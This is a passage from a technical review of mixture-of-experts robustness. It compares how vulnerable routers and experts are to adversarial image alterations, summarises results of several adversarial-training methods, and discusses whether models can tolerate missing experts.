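Later studies of image models found that routers are vulnerable but did not show that they are the main weakness. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary adversarial training worked worse on a network with experts than on a small dense network the size of one path through it. Adversarial training of the routers alone raised accuracy on altered images from 0% to 38%, still below the small dense network's 48%. The routers then made all the same choices as for the originals on 76% of the altered images, but the network still misclassified more than half of these. Training the experts as well improved the predictions but made the routers less stable. Alternating between training the routers and training the experts worked better, scoring 1 to 4 points above the full dense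 network.

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the vulnerability of the router with that of the experts. Accuracy was 92% on clean images, about 55% on images altered to target the router, and 3% on images altered to target the experts. One search for alterations that target the whole model left accuracy at 53%, although the most harmful of these should do at least as much damage as any that target only the experts. The search therefore missed more harmful alterations, and the router may also be less robust than its 55% suggests.

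The router can still undermine adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy drop suddenly when the router switched to an expert that had learned little about altered images. Training the router's second-choice expert to give similar outputs on clean and altered images raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 69%.

In *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025), adding experts to image classifiers helped little without adversarial training. With it, some experts used alone resisted image alterations better than the full model with its router, so the router had evidently not learned to choose the most resistant experts. *MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that language models with experts can be more reliable than dense ones, but that the result is sensitive to training settings.

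### Bad inputs and missing experts

Resistance to bad inputs is weak evidence that a model can still work after losing an expert, because noise filtering and spare capacity are different properties. In the example with four features, each expert filters out irrelevant noise, but destroying one leaves a quarter of the inputs without a suitable expert. If a model instead has two identical experts, either can replace the other, but an input that causes an error in one will cause the same error in the other.

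Partial overlap between experts could help both when the router is misled and when the first-choice expert is missing, since a different expert then processes the token. But small alterations mostly change close decisions, where Puigcerver and colleagues think the experts agree. Losing an expert also affects tokens for which it was the clear first choice. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts must differ on such inputs, because otherwise their model would be no more accurate than a dense one.

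A model that tolerates missing experts won't necessarily resist noisy or adversarial inputs either. When DeepSeek V3 ran without some of its experts, its routers could still use an accurate input to select the next-best ones. A noisy or adversarial input can cause the router to select an unsuitable expert and also corrupt what that expert receives.

Some training methods might make experts both more specialised and better substitutes for one another. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) gave more weight during training to experts with high losses, so that a router's lower-ranked choices would be less harmful. When they forced tokens to middle-ranked experts, the additional loss was 4.3% smaller than in a model with standard training. The experts also became more specialised by subject, so better substitutes don't have to be interchangeable. But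 the improvement is small, and the test used intact inputs, so it is more like losing an expert than receiving a bad input.
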